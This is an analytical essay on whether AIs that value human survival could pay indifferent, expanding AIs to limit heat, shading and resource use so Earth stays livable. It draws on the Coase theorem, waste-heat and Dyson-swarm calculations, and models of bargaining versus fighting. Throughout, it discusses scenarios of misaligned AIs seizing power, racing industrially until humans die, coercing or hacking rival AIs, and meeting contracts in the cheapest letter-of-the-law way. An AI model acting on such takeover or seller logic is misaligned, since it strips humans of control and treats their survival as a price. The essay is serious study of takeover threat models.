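# Could AIs that care about humans pay other AIs to keep Earth livable?

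## What is being proposed, and what does the Coase theorem say?

Paid restraint is a hypothetical arrangement in which the few artificial intelligences (AIs) that care whether humans survive would pay the rest to limit their industry, much as a household might pay the workshop next door to stop hammering at night. It assumes that many powerful AIs share the economy, that none of them rules it, and that most are indifferent to humans. Without restraint, their factories, power plants and solar collectors would multiply until the heat, pollution or shade made Earth unlivable for people.

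Here, a friendly AI is one that values human survival on Earth enough to spend some of its own resources on it. An expanding AI is indifferent to humans, and its growth would damage the planet, but it might accept payment to hold back. The friendly AI would pay the expanding AI to keep the planet livable by limiting its heat, pollution, shading of sunlight or use of Earth's matter. Economists call this kind of damage an externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on others and that the party itself does not bear.

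*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) gives the best-known account of how such damage could happen without a culprit, in a story Critch called the production web. It begins with software that can read a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers hand it most of their work. Companies that hesitate fall behind, so nearly all of them automate, and the most automated ones start trading mainly with each other in materials, construction and utilities, and with robot factories that can build almost anything. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are causing harm. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies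 are too well defended, and too involved in meeting basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, gradually run out.

Critch wrote three versions of the story, changing which jobs the software takes over first and how the banks respond, and all three end the same way. Competitive pressure to produce drives the outcome, whichever company takes which step. The story is weak evidence, since it shows only that such a path is conceivable. But it suggests a problem with payment, because a buyer who paid one company to stop might soon find another doing the same work. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where changing the whole group's mind can be easier than holding back one walker.

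He saw two kinds of remedy. One is to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the other is to ease the competitive pressure by finding more cooperative ways for the agents to deal with each other. Paid restraint falls between them. Only a few of the agents need the preference, and they are supposed to get the others to show restraint by paying them.

### Where the idea comes from

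A few web searches in October 2026 found no text describing the whole arrangement, in which friendly AIs pay rival AIs on the same planet, though the searches could easily have missed a forum comment. Texts describing parts of the arrangement are easier to find.

The nearest thing to this proposal is a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He asks what would happen to people if misaligned AIs (AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power. He thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AIs had some motive to prevent it. One possible motive is that other powerful entities would compensate an AI for keeping humans alive. He names two kinds, aliens whom the AI might meet and partners in acausal trade, which is a bargain between parties who cannot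 communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. He does not mention payment from a friendlier AI. He guesses that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so he thinks a weak incentive might be enough.

Elsewhere in the same notes, Greenblatt describes the problem that paid restraint is meant to solve. He writes that a small motive to spare humans may fail if several AIs are competing in a massive industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by sparing humans on their own. He does not connect the two remarks, but together they make up almost all of the proposal, in which the compensation comes from inside the race and goes to all the competing AIs at once.

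Other writers have considered having humans pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers whether humanity could pay for its own sunlight, and doubts it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* discusses humans paying an AI to make it less inclined to seize power in the first place. One reader of those notes objected that an AI company cannot guarantee its long-term promises, because nobody knows whether it will still have any power when they fall due. A friendly AI with its own resources would be better able to guarantee its promises, provided it kept those resources. An older idea is that a hostile AI would spare humans because it might be living in a simulation, or because of acausal trade. The earliest mention cited in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

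In Thompson's (2025) economic model, a greedy superintelligence stops short of taking everything from humans because they can flee to its rivals, because it has a lasting stake in what they produce, or because they can withhold future output. All three mechanisms depend on humans producing something the AI wants. Paid restraint is meant for the bleaker case in which humans may produce nothing the expanding AIs want, and their survival has value only to a third party willing to pay for it.

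Bargains among AIs also appear in fiction written as forecasting. In the 2026 scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 weighs killing or disempowering humanity against making a deal with humans. A reader's comment on the scenario describes a treaty that caps Agent-4 at 25% of the resources of space and a second AI at 50%. A superintelligence that rules the Earth enforces these limits with robot police. The treaty is a form of restraint, but it depends on a ruler, and paid restraint has to work without one. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that bargaining between powerful AI systems could break down catastrophically even if each system were successfully aligned, and that humans cannot safely leave the AIs to solve this problem themselves.

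### Coase's cattle

The argument for expecting such a bargain comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Economists of the time mostly followed Arthur Pigou, who held that the state should tax an activity that harms others. Coase objected that such harm runs in both directions. A confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but silencing it harms the confectioner. The aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and the neighbours may be able to settle between themselves which one that is.

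In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. Crops sell at $1 a ton, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. Coase did not say what a steer earns, so suppose each one brings the rancher $2.50 a year after costs other than crop damage, and his pasture holds three.

In the first case, the farmer holds the right, so the rancher must pay for whatever his cattle eat. Each steer earns the rancher $2.50. The first costs him $1 in damages and the second $2, so both are profitable. The third would cost him $3, so he stops at two.

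If the rancher instead has the right to let his cattle roam without paying for the damage, he starts with three. The farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher would give it up for anything above $2.50. These limits are their reservation prices, the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. Because the farmer's limit is higher than the rancher's, they can settle on a price between the two, say $2.75. They will not agree on a price for the second steer, because it does only $2 of damage and the rancher still wants $2.50 for it, so the herd is again two.

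| | Farmer holds the right | Rancher holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Steers kept | 2 | 2 |
| Payment | Rancher pays $3 | Farmer pays $2.75 |
| Rancher ends with | $2.00 | $7.75 |
| Farmer's loss | $0 | $5.75 |
| Joint gain | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Without a bargain in the second case, the rancher would earn $7.50 and the farmer would lose $6, for a joint gain of $1.50. These outcomes are the disagreement point, which is what each man gets if the talks fail. The bargain raises the joint gain by 50 cents, which the two men split equally in this example.

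Two details of Coase's version carry over to AIs. First, the farmer can fence his land for $9 a year, so he will never pay more than that for relief, however many cattle threaten his crop. Likewise, a friendly AI that could shield the Earth by itself would pay no more than the shield costs. Second, the total that the farmer can be induced to pay depends on his belief about the baseline, which is the size the herd would have been without his money. Coase claimed that a mistaken belief about the baseline changes the payment but not the final size of the herd.

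In the proposal, the rancher corresponds to an expanding AI and the steers to units of its industry. The farmer's counterpart is harder to identify. The people who would suffer on an overheated Earth own little in this scenario and may have no part in the bargaining. A friendly AI would bargain on their behalf, but it loses something only because it values their survival. The damage also grows less smoothly than the crop loss. Each additional ton of wheat saved is worth a dollar, but cutting the heat from far too much to slightly too much may save nobody.

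### Two claims and their conditions

Coase never stated a theorem. The economist George Stigler named it later, and Lü (2025) points out in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* that Coase's original article contains no exact formulation. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) gives the usual modern version, which combines two claims. The efficiency claim is that parties with clear rights and costless bargaining will reach a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same optimum whoever holds the right at the start.

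For the proof, let h be the amount of the harmful activity, E(h) the expanding AI's benefit from it, and F(h) the value to the friendly AI of the resulting Earth. Both E and F are measured in units of resources. Left alone, the expanding AI picks the level h* that maximizes E. Suppose the friendly AI can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

- If the friendly AI holds the right to an undamaged Earth, it can sell permission to pollute. The expanding AI will pay at most E(h) − E(0), so the friendly AI ends up with F(h) + E(h) − E(0).
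- If the expanding AI holds the right to pollute, the friendly AI has to buy restraint. The price is at least E(h*) − E(h), which leaves the friendly AI with F(h) + E(h) − E(h*).

The two totals differ only by a constant, so the same h is best in both. That h also maximizes the joint benefit E + F.

Efficiency in this narrow sense accounts for human lives only through F, the amount the friendly AI would give up for them. If F is less than what the expanding AI would lose by holding back, the efficient outcome is a ruined Earth, and the theorem predicts that bargaining will lead to it.

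The conditions are demanding, and Coase himself called costless trading "a very unrealistic assumption". The rights have to be clear before anyone can trade them. Among AIs that answer to no government, a right to heat the oceans may mean only that nobody can prevent it. Each side must also know what the deal is worth to the other, or a seller can exaggerate the cost of restraint. Coase's list of transaction costs includes finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract and inspecting to make sure the other side keeps it. AI agents might make negotiating much easier, but they may not do the same for inspection. Somebody also has to enforce the deal. Coase took courts for granted, and Deryugina and colleagues stress how much real bargains of this kind depend on public institutions.

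Their less obvious assumptions include that the parties are rational and that they value a thing equally whether or not they already own it. There must also be no wealth effect, which means that being richer or poorer does not change how much of the harmful activity a party would accept at a given price. This last assumption is necessary for the invariance claim, which is that the outcome is the same whichever party holds the right. Lü credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with the proof.

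When trading costs more than it gains, Coase expected people to turn to other arrangements. A single firm might buy up both activities, a government might regulate them, or everyone might put up with the harm. The 2026 scenario has a counterpart to the single firm, in which two AIs fuse into one entity so that neither can betray the other.

### An illustrative cast

Suppose that three friendly AIs, the buyers, together hold 1% of all resources, and that ten expanding AIs, the sellers, hold 9.9% each. These numbers are invented and aren't anyone's forecast. The buyers together would own about a tenth as much as any one seller.

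That makes thirteen parties, but strictly the theorem covers only two. Deryugina and colleagues report that Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva proved that coordination problems hinder an efficient result when there is more than one polluter or more than one victim. Bargains among more than two parties can still leave them better off than no bargain would.

This example also shows how much depends on the no-wealth-effect condition. Suppose restraint would cost the ten sellers a combined 2% of all resources, a figure chosen only for contrast. If the sellers hold the right to expand, the friendly AIs can't buy them out even by spending everything they have, and the Earth becomes unlivable. If the friendly AIs instead held an enforceable right to a livable Earth, the sellers would have to buy it from them and could offer up to 2%. Accepting would triple the friendly AIs' wealth, but an AI that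 cared enough about humans would refuse, and people would survive. Both outcomes are efficient, and they differ only because of who held the right at the start. If restraint cost a billionth of all resources, as in Greenblatt's guess, the friendly AIs could easily pay for it out of their 1%.

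## What would restraint cost the expanding AIs?

An expanding AI that spared the Earth would give up a little sunlight, run less industry on the planet's surface, leave the oceans and rock alone, and reach the rest of the universe slightly later. These losses set its reservation price, the smallest payment it would accept for sparing the Earth. They are almost zero for a patient AI whose rivals also hold back, but an AI that holds back alone could lose several percent of everything it would otherwise have owned.

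### Sunlight

By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, catches a disc of it with area πR². With R = 6,371 km and d = 150 million km, the Earth's share of the Sun's output is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts this in money. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault will not hand it to you just because he can afford to. That seems right as an argument against expecting charity. But a man who won't give away $77 may still part with it for $78.

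How closely an AI could hold its loss to that figure depends on how it collects sunlight. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm would be made from the planet Mercury and orbit at about Mercury's distance, and its mirrors would have the same total area as a sphere of that radius. Almost no sunlight would get past, so anyone who wanted the Earth lit would have to leave a gap.

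If the Sun were a point, a gap that followed the Earth would take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm. A fixed gap would have to be a strip around the whole sphere in the plane of the Earth's orbit, as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun. That width is w = 2R/d = 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians, where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. Such a narrow strip would cover w/2 of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The fixed gap would be about 90,000 times as large as the moving one because the whole strip would stay open all year, while the Earth is behind only one spot of it at a time.

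Both figures are too low for a real swarm because the Sun is not a point. Seen from the Earth, it is a disc half a degree wide, and a collector anywhere in front of that disc blocks some of the light. At Mercury's distance, the patch that has to stay clear is about 860,000 km across. A gap sized for a point Sun would be only 5,000 km across and would let through about 0.003% of normal daylight. The larger patch covers 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and the fixed strip widens for the same reason to 0.7% of it. Most of the light that goes through the patch misses the Earth, though, and a second layer of collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could catch it. That would bring the loss back down towards the amount of light that lands on the Earth.

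| Gap in the swarm | Share of sunlight lost if the Sun were a point | Share lost with the real Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strip, one layer | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Gap that follows the Earth, one layer | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gap that follows the Earth, second layer outside | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

This geometry leaves out the engineering. If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* calls a gap that follows the Earth possible but not easy to set up, because collectors nearer the Sun must orbit faster than the Earth. The fixed strip would be harder, because every tilted orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice, so freely orbiting collectors could not stay out of the strip. The simplest solution may be for each collector to turn edge-on as it passes between the Earth and the Sun. A collector circling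 at Mercury's distance in the Earth's own plane would have to do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days. Armstrong and Sandberg expect their collectors to have plenty of energy for small course corrections, so the manoeuvre itself should use little of their supply.

An AI might want the Sun for its matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the physical limit on how fast a computer can run rises with its mass-energy. An AI that planned to take the Sun apart would give up nearly all the mass in the Solar System by leaving it lit. It could instead take the Sun and light the Earth artificially. Fusing about 270 kg of hydrogen a second would match the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, and doing so for five billion years would use roughly two parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass,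 though the Earth would also need something else to orbit.

### Heat

The trouble on the ground would start long before anyone finished a swarm. Nearly all the energy that a factory or a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the planet can only get rid of extra heat by becoming warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the balance with one equation:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

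The left side is the heat coming in. S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. A is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Q is industry's waste heat per square metre. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. The right side is the heat going out, which grows with the fourth power of the surface temperature T. The symbol σ is a physical constant, and τ accounts for the heat that the atmosphere sends back down.

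Now let q be the waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and let T₀ be today's temperature, about 288 K. Dividing the equation with waste heat by the same equation without it removes both τ and σ, and leaves

T/T₀ = (1 + q)^¼.

If q, the heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, is 1%, T rises by about a quarter of 1%, which is 0.7 K. Heat equal to 1% of all the sunlight that arrives, including the part the Earth reflects, is 1.4% of what it absorbs and raises T by 1.0 K.

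The formula probably underestimates the warming. Balbi and Lingam tested it on a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, where it gave 0.36 K and a climate model had given 0.44 to 0.54 K. They also warn that the formula ignores any changes the warming causes in the atmosphere.

Their paper collects three warming thresholds from earlier research. A fast rise of 6 K might collapse biodiversity worldwide. A rise of 12 K could cause enough heat stress to make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. At a rise of about 42 K, the planet could begin to lose its water. The table shows the limit on industry that their formula gives for each threshold, taking humanity's present energy use as 20 trillion watts.

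| Warming | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1% | 60 |
| 6 K | 9% | 500 |
| 12 K | 18% | 1,000 |
| 42 K | 72% | 4,300 |

A cap of 0.7 K would therefore let the AIs run industry on Earth that used sixty times as much energy as humanity does now. If industry started at humanity's current energy use and doubled every year, it would reach the cap in six years. Another six years of doubling would bring the warming to about 40 K. The AIs would still lose little in the long run by accepting the cap, because it doesn't limit industry in space, and the heat it allows on Earth is only about three trillionths of the Sun's output. It would slow growth during the years when most of the factories are still on Earth.

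Solar power could raise the cap somewhat. Panels on the ground warm the planet only by absorbing sunlight it would otherwise have reflected, and Balbi and Lingam find that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil plants of the same power. But the AIs would have to cover an area larger than Canada to reach the 0.7 K limit this way, and restraint is supposed to protect the land too.

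The swarm's waste heat could also overheat the Earth. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a third of the captured light becomes useful work and the rest escapes as infrared. If that heat spread evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap, plus two thirds as much again from the collectors. By the same formula, that would warm the Earth by 40 to 50 K. For people to survive, the AIs would have to direct the heat away from Earth as well as leave a gap.

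Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, reaches a similar conclusion for swarms built of solar cells. He finds that life on Earth could continue only if the swarm lay beyond the Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would warm and need some form of temperature control. In his worked example, a partial sphere at a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun warms the Earth by less than 3 K and collects 4% of the Sun's power, about 760 billion times what humanity uses. Peters derives the 4% from the amount of material available in the Solar System, so the other 96% isn't power given up to spare the Earth.

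### Earth's matter, and delay

*If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI starting out on Earth would find oceans to use as coolant and rock to turn into space probes. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds the biosphere to the list, recalling an old calculation that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same ground. None of this is worth much to an AI that already has a swarm. Boiling away every ocean would absorb about as much heat as the Sun gives off in ten seconds, and the biosphere's energy amounts to less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs rock only from Mercury, which has an eighteenth of the Earth's mass. The planet's materials are valuable early on, when using them would let an AI grow faster, so an AI that spared them would mainly lose time.

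Greenblatt also thinks the main loss would probably be time. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he guesses that keeping people alive would slow the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He bases his figure of well under a billionth on this guess. A commenter named Paul, writing under *But why would the AI kill us?*, similarly thought the slowdown was more like a month than a year, and put the gain from killing humans between one part in a billion and one in a trillion. These are personal judgements, and neither man shows a calculation behind the month. Both the length of the delay and how much the AIs would lose from it need testing.

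Cosmology lets us estimate fairly well how much expanding AIs would lose by waiting. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so each year some distant galaxies become permanently unreachable, even for a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that the reachable volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. The proportion is much the same for probes travelling at any speed from 2% of light speed upwards. A month's delay would therefore lose the AIs about one part in 60 billion of the volume they could reach, and a five-year delay about one part in a billion.

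Stars burning unused in the meantime add a loss of about the same size, since a year is about one five-billionth of the Sun's remaining life. But Ord points out that a year's wait would cause no net loss if it made the probes faster by even one part in 5 billion. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, probes at 80% of light speed could reach 762 million galaxies, while probes at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. An AI that spent its month of restraint improving its probes might therefore lose nothing. Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, and he warns that his limits may not apply if the universe's expansion isn't accelerating.

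The figure of one month is harder to defend. While industry grows exponentially, a delay equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings lost. With yearly doubling, a delay of only a month means that restraint leaves the AIs' industry no more than 6% smaller than it would have been when growth moves into space. The heat cap could easily shrink it by more. Limits of 0.7 K and 42 K are about six doublings apart, so if industry had to grow to the limit on Earth before it could leave, restraint would cause a delay of about six years.

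Expansion probably wouldn't require much industry on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that build more collectors. On their assumptions, the machines would finish dismantling the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The AIs could launch the equipment to start this from Earth without coming near any heat limit. Whether Greenblatt's estimate of a one-month delay is right depends on how early they could do so, which nobody knows. But his conclusion about price hardly depends on it, because even the six-year delay would lose the AIs only slightly more than a billionth of what they could reach.

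A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still a galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI that slightly likes the Earth and strongly likes galaxies would take the galaxy, just as someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents never buys apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that cared enough to spend a billionth of its resources. The reader seems right that we can't count on such an AI. Many AIs might have linear returns, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much to them as the last. An AI like that could still be paid to hold back, but a month of restraint would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, so it will want at least that much in exchange.

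### Waiting alone

So far we have assumed that all the expanding AIs wait together. If they all lose the same month, each keeps the same share of a total that is one part in 60 billion smaller.

If one AI waits while the others keep expanding, it falls behind. While industry doubles every D years, a delay of t years leaves that AI at 2^(−t/D) of the size it would otherwise have reached. With yearly doubling, a one-month delay leaves it at 94.4%, which is 5.6% smaller than a rival that started at the same size and didn't stop. That loss is more than three billion times what it would lose if every AI waited for the month.

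| Doubling time | Loss from waiting a month alone | Loss from waiting a year alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1% | 13% |
| 1 year | 5.6% | 50% |
| 1 month | 50% | 99.98% |

In the illustrative example, ten sellers each hold 9.9% of all resources. If one of them alone waited a month, its share would drop to about 9.4%. The others would gain that half a percent of all resources, which is half of everything the three friendly AIs own.

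Paul described the same effect for AIs at war. Going a couple of days faster hardly changes what society as a whole can get, but it can give one side a much larger share. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If size alone decides the fight, an AI that lags by a few percent might lose everything, in which case the table understates the loss.

The loss from restraint could also be smaller than estimated. Falling behind matters only if an AI's final share depends on how fast it grew. If the AIs had already divided the Solar System and the galaxies by treaty, a late starter would still get its share and would lose little more than it would if all the AIs delayed together.

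Even if all the AIs restrain themselves together, their relative shares can still change. A limit on heat or land use most affects the AIs with most of their industry on Earth. Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, one with 90% of it on Earth and the other with 10%, and the limit delays growth on Earth by a month but doesn't affect growth elsewhere. If industry doubles every year, the first AI ends up about 4.5% behind the second, even though both kept the agreement. The first would be right to ask for more money, and the second might support strict limits because they hurt its rival.

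### Impatient sellers

The price also stays low only if the expanding AIs are patient. Greenblatt says a slight motive to spare humans might fail because of an uncoordinated race, impatience, or plain irrationality or neglect, and he puts the chance that some such reason applies at around 20%. The impatient AI he has in mind would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay.

Even slight impatience is enough to reach that point. An AI that values next year's resources 0.0012% less than this year's loses a millionth of its future's value from a month's delay. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, as a human investor might, it would lose about 0.4%, which is 250 million times what a patient AI loses. Having all the AIs wait together wouldn't reduce this loss, because it comes from the delay itself and not from falling behind the others.

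An AI that discounts at 5% a year also cares very little about distant galaxies, because anything it receives a century from now counts for less than 1% of its face value. It cares about the Solar System over the next few decades. The 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of sunlight lost through a gap is therefore sunlight it wants, and the heat cap applies during the years that matter most to it.

But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI gains less from seizing power, because it heavily discounts rewards that come only after the takeover is complete, and that it is more likely to accept a deal with humans. It should also be open to payment from a patient friendly AI, which could hand over energy or factories now and take its own reward later. This difference in patience gives them more to trade than two patient AIs would have, but the friendly AI needs to have enough resources early on.

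### Less than a living Earth

A friendly AI short of money could ask the expanding AIs to preserve less. Greenblatt ranks three outcomes from most to least expensive: preserving the Earth, keeping people's bodies alive somewhere, and keeping only uploads, which are digital copies of their minds running on computers. His figure of under a billionth is for the whole Earth, and he thinks uploads might cost closer to a trillionth. He gives no separate figure for keeping bodies alive.

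In a shelter, people could survive while the oceans boiled outside. If Anyone Builds It estimates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. That covers only the energy in their food. Crops store roughly 1% of the light that falls on them, so growing the food would take about 80 trillion watts of light, or about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. Air, water and cooling would take more energy. The larger saving for the sellers would come from dropping the heat cap. Once everyone was indoors, the AIs could run as much industry on the surface as their machines could stand, and the only delay would be the time it took to build housing for eight billion people.

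Uploads need hardly any matter. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that recording the connections in one brain takes about 100 terabytes, and that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, the recordings for all of humanity would fit into about 130 grams. Running the minds would also take computers and power, but the expanding AIs would again lose mainly time, since somebody has to scan eight billion people before the planet becomes unlivable. At Ord's rate, a delay of a little under two days would use up Greenblatt's trillionth.

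Some of those people would call it dying. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. *But why would the AI kill us?* predicts that an AI with faint concern for humans might build an improved facsimile of them, and doesn't count that as survival either. A seller has an incentive to deliver the cheapest thing that fits the wording of the contract, so a friendly AI that wants people to keep living outdoors under the Sun would have to specify that. When patient sellers all wait together, the friendly AI saves less than a billionth by accepting anything else. The cheaper outcomes become tempting when the sellers are impatient or each has to wait alone, because every week of delay is then a real loss.

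## Why would stronger AIs sell rather than take, and could the friendly AIs afford the price?

The farmer in Coase's example could offer the rancher $2.75 because a court would have stopped the rancher from taking it, but the friendly AIs have no court to protect them. Each seller in the illustrative cast owns almost ten times as much as the three friendly AIs combined, so it might accept their payment, seize the rest of their wealth and keep expanding. Vahabi (2010), in *Appropriation, violent enforcement, and transaction costs*, argues that Coase's reasoning doesn't apply to cases like this, because a theory of voluntary exchange cannot capture how coercion works. Among armed parties, the disagreement point depends on what each could seize or defend, and we need some idea of that before we can say anything about a price.

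### Rights without courts

People have sometimes created property rights without a government's help. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, defines a right to land as the expectation that your decisions about it will take effect, which requires being able to keep others off. In February 1848, California's military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land without replacing them. His soldiers earned $7 a month, and many deserted to look for gold. Umbeck assumes that every miner would steal whenever he gained by it. He argues that the miners would still agree on who owned what once the land was valuable enough to justify negotiating and enforcing an agreement, and he finds that they did.

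How secure those rights were is disputed. According to *Order Without Law*, the miners' codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim-holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. Clay and Wright's *Gold Rush Legacy* reports that jumping somebody else's claim became the most common way to get one, because the rules often favoured whoever would work the ground sooner. That is a bad precedent for Earth, because a planet that somebody is keeping cool and green would look a lot like an unworked claim to the expanding AIs.

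Holcombe (2014), in *The economic theory of rights*, generalizes the idea by arguing that people have the rights they are willing to claim and able to enforce, either themselves or through somebody else. By that definition, the friendly AIs could have a right to their own factories, which they can guard, without having any right to a cool Earth, because they can't stop other AIs from heating the atmosphere. So the friendly AIs have to pay the other AIs to keep Earth cool.

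### When fighting pays

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, describes a model of two sides, A and B, that both want the same prize. They first spend amounts e_A and e_B on arms, and then either fight or settle. In the version that economists use most, A's chance of winning a fight is

e_Aᵐ ÷ (e_Aᵐ + e_Bᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. Suppose the three friendly AIs fight one seller, and both sides spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms. With m = 1, the friendly AIs win 9% of the time. With m = 2 they win 1%, and with m = 3 about 0.1%.

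In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) finds that a world without a ruler lasts only if this decisiveness is low, so that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it collapses into disorder or a hierarchy. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, gets the opposite result for groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. That result may not apply here, because an AI that runs as a million copies with a single goal might have no such shirkers.

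Even a side that expects to win may prefer to settle, because wars destroy things. Suppose a seller and the friendly AIs both claim the same asteroids, the seller has a 90% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 40% of the asteroids' value. On average, fighting would leave the seller with 54% of the original value and the friendly AIs with 6%. If they settle and share equally the 40% that a war would have destroyed, the seller gets 74% and the friendly AIs get 26%. The same reasoning applies to wealth that the friendly AIs already own, if a seller can credibly threaten to take it. They might then have to give up most of it to avoid a war, leaving little to spend on Earth.

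Arms also cost money. In Skaperdas's model, if two equally matched sides know they will split the prize in half regardless of strength, neither buys arms. If the split follows their odds of winning, each spends a quarter of the prize on arms, which uses up half of it even though nobody fights. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) finds that two evenly matched sides may spend more on arms to guard a settlement than they would for a war.

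Skaperdas lists several reasons why settling is usually better than fighting, including that people dislike risk and that extra resources bring diminishing returns. Those two reasons don't apply to a seller with linear returns, which values a 50% chance of two galaxies as much as one galaxy for certain. The main deterrent for such a seller is the destruction that fighting causes.

Patience can make war more attractive. Skaperdas points out that a victory may keep paying off far into the future, while an armed peace only preserves the way things are. Suppose two equal AIs contest a prize that renews every year, and a war would destroy 40% of the first year's prize. In peace, each gets half the prize and spends 15% of the whole prize on arms, which leaves it 35% a year. If they fight, each can expect only 15% in the first year, which is half of the remaining 60% minus the 15% spent on arms.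 But the winner then has the whole prize every year and no longer needs arms, so each side can expect an average of 50% a year from then on. War therefore leaves each AI 20 points worse off in the first year and 15 points better off, on average, in every later year. An AI that values next year's income at more than 57% of this year's would choose to fight. So the patient sellers who would charge least for restraint may also be the most willing to go to war.

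That example has only two AIs, which matters a lot because with ten sellers, the winner of a war would still face nine armed rivals that had kept growing while it fought. The friendly AIs also own so little that a seller that captured everything they had, undamaged, would gain only 1% of all resources, or about a tenth of what it already owns. If industry doubles every year, a seller loses about as much when its growth stops for eight weeks. So the friendly AIs only need to be able to hold up an attacker for eight weeks to leave it no better off for attacking, even if they would lose the war.

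They could also commit to defending their property even when doing so would take far more resources than it is worth. David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of Britain, which spent heavily to defend a few thinly populated islands near the South Pole because giving them up would have put more valuable territories at risk. A friendly AI might rig its factories to destroy themselves if captured. None of this would help against a seller that could quietly break into the friendly AIs' computers and take control of everything in an afternoon. The case for selling depends on theft being slow or destructive, and nobody knows whether it would be.

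### Thompson's superintelligence

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) considers whether a superintelligence would buy from humans or steal from them. The AI cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which they own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI will steal something, but it may take only part of what they produce each year and leave them enough to make staying worthwhile.

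Let S be what it gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each year after that, and T what it gets each year by skimming. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures its patience, with higher values for more patient AIs. Skimming is the better choice if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

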